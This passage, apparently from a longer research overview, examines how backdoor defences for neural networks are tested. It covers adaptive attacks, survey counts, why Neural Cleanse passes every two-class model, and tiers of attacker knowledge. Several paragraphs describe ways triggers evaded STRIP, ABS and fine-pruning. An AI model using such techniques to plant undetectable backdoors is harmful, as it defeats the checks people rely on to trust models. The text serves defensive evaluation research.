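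Designers who revise a defence after an attack have to test it again, using an attack designed for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which loses its value once someone has used it to improve the model. *TED-LaST*, a revised detector, still needs such a test.

### What backdoor researchers usually test

Veldanda and Garg found three common pitfalls in tests of backdoor defences.

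- Designers try only one set of training settings for the attack. Fine-pruning had removed a sunglasses backdoor from a face-recognition network, but when Veldanda and Garg trained the same backdoor with other settings, its ASR after fine-pruning was 96%. Clean inputs now activated the backdoor's neurons too.
- Designers restrict the kind of backdoor. STRIP expects every triggered input to go to the same class. When the trigger changed each digit to the next one, STRIP missed 99% of triggered images.
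- Designers do not attack their own stated assumptions. A detector called ABS assumes that one neuron can activate the backdoor by itself. A trigger made of two shapes, both of which had to be present, evaded it.

One study tested defences against nine kinds of backdoor and counted a defence as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 20%. Fine-pruning succeeded against one of the nine, and no defence succeeded against all of them.

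Five years later, in November 2025, Abad and colleagues published their survey of 183 defences. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% act during it. Few act before training or combine stages, and fewer than 1% cover all stages. The survey's introduction states that researchers "almost never" test defences against attackers who know about them, but by the survey's own count, 58% were tested this way, including 55% of those at AI conferences and 67% of those at security conferences.

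The count is better evidence than the introduction, but it probably overstates how common such tests are across the field, because the survey mainly covers nine leading conferences. It also doesn't measure how strong the tests were. Given what happened to the 13 defences against adversarial examples, 58% is an upper limit on the share with a convincing test.

Only nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were. This matters because an attack can be hard to see in the image but obvious in the network's latent representations or weights, as WaNet is. Testing a defence on ten attacks that all leave the same trace is in effect testing it on one. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places over running more of them.

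### When a defence fails without an adaptive attacker

A defence can also fail against an ordinary attack because the dataset or network has changed. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with five published attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet. On ImageNet, only a data filter called Meta-Sift kept the attack success rate at about 1% or less while preserving useful accuracy, between 66% and 80%. Every other defence left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish.

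All five of these attacks are standard ones that do not target any of the tested defences, although the survey's introduction describes some of them as adaptive. The experiments therefore show that the defences transfer poorly to harder tasks, but Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some look worse than they are. Meta-Sift, the best defence on ImageNet, left CIFAR-100 models with an average accuracy of only 9% to 13%, even when the training data contained no poison. Better settings might have prevented this.

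Qiu and colleagues deliberately excluded adaptive attacks. They used triggers that covered 3.5% of the image and worked on every source class, exactly what *Neural Cleanse* and ABS expect. One failure of *Neural Cleanse* follows from its formula. Suppose a model has only two classes, with mask sizes a and b, where a is smaller. The median is halfway between them, so both sizes lie at the same distance d from it. The median absolute deviation is then also d, and

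anomaly index = d / (1.4826·d) ≈ 0.67

*Neural Cleanse* gives every model with two classes a score of 0.67, whatever the sizes of the two masks. A model whose masks cover 5 and 500 pixels gets the same score. This is below the threshold of 2, so *Neural Cleanse* passes every two-class model.

*Neural Cleanse* did badly on large networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network and dataset. *Neural Cleanse* told the two models apart in only one combination. It judged both models clean in five and flagged both as backdoored in two. ABS missed backdoors planted at a poison rate of 11%, although their attack success rate was above 99%.

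In one case that is harder to classify, they evaded ABS by limiting how far each weight could move from its value in a clean model, which spread the backdoor over many neurons. They do not count this as an adaptive attack, but it breaks the assumption ABS relies on, and an attacker who had read about ABS might well do the same.

If a defence fails on a larger network, its designers may only need to adjust its settings or replace a formula, but if it fails because an attacker has removed the property it looks for, they need to find another property. To tell these failures apart, a tester can first reproduce the defence's original result with an ordinary attack, then change only the attack, and separately change only the dataset or network. If the ordinary attack already succeeds in the new setting, an adaptive attack's success there does not show that adaptation defeated the defence.

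Adaptive attacks need testing in several settings as much as defences do. Qiu and colleagues write that an adaptive attack, once developed, works regardless of the dataset or task, but the results for Adaptive-Blend contradict this, because Spectral Signatures caught far more of its samples with one network than with another.

### How much the attacker should know

Assuming that the attacker knows everything may seem unfair to the defence. A real attacker may not know which defence a company uses, and one who can only poison the training data may know little about how the model is trained. Attackers also cannot plan for a defence that does not exist yet, so a new scanner may work on models they released years ago.

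The standard argument for assuming that the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Most backdoor defences are public, often with code, and a company that relies on hiding which one it uses loses that protection if the choice leaks. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. In their view, stopping such an attacker is the bare minimum and does not suggest that the defence will stop anyone else.

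The principle still allows some secrets. According to Carlini and colleagues, the defender must be able to replace such a secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers that a defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. The choice of defence does not meet the first, because a company cannot switch methods every time someone learns which one it uses. A fixed set of trusted images meets the first condition only partly, because replacing it takes human labour.

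A test with full knowledge is the most informative one if the defence passes, because less informed attackers should do no better. If the defence fails, the test does not show how much it would hinder a less informed attacker. For that reason it is worth reporting several levels of knowledge:

- the attacker does not know about the defence and uses a standard attack
- the attacker knows the method, but not the defender's data or settings, and has to practise on a substitute
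- the attacker knows everything except random numbers drawn after the attack.

If the ASRs at these levels of attacker knowledge are 3%, 12% and 80%, the defence gives useful protection as long as its data and settings stay secret, and a user can judge how long that is likely to be. If they are 3%, 78% and 80%, keeping the settings secret adds almost no protection, and anyone who has read the paper can break the defence. In both cases, 80% is the figure to compare with other defences. Testers can also vary the defender's knowledge. *Phantom Transfer* did this by telling the filters what the attacker was trying to promote.
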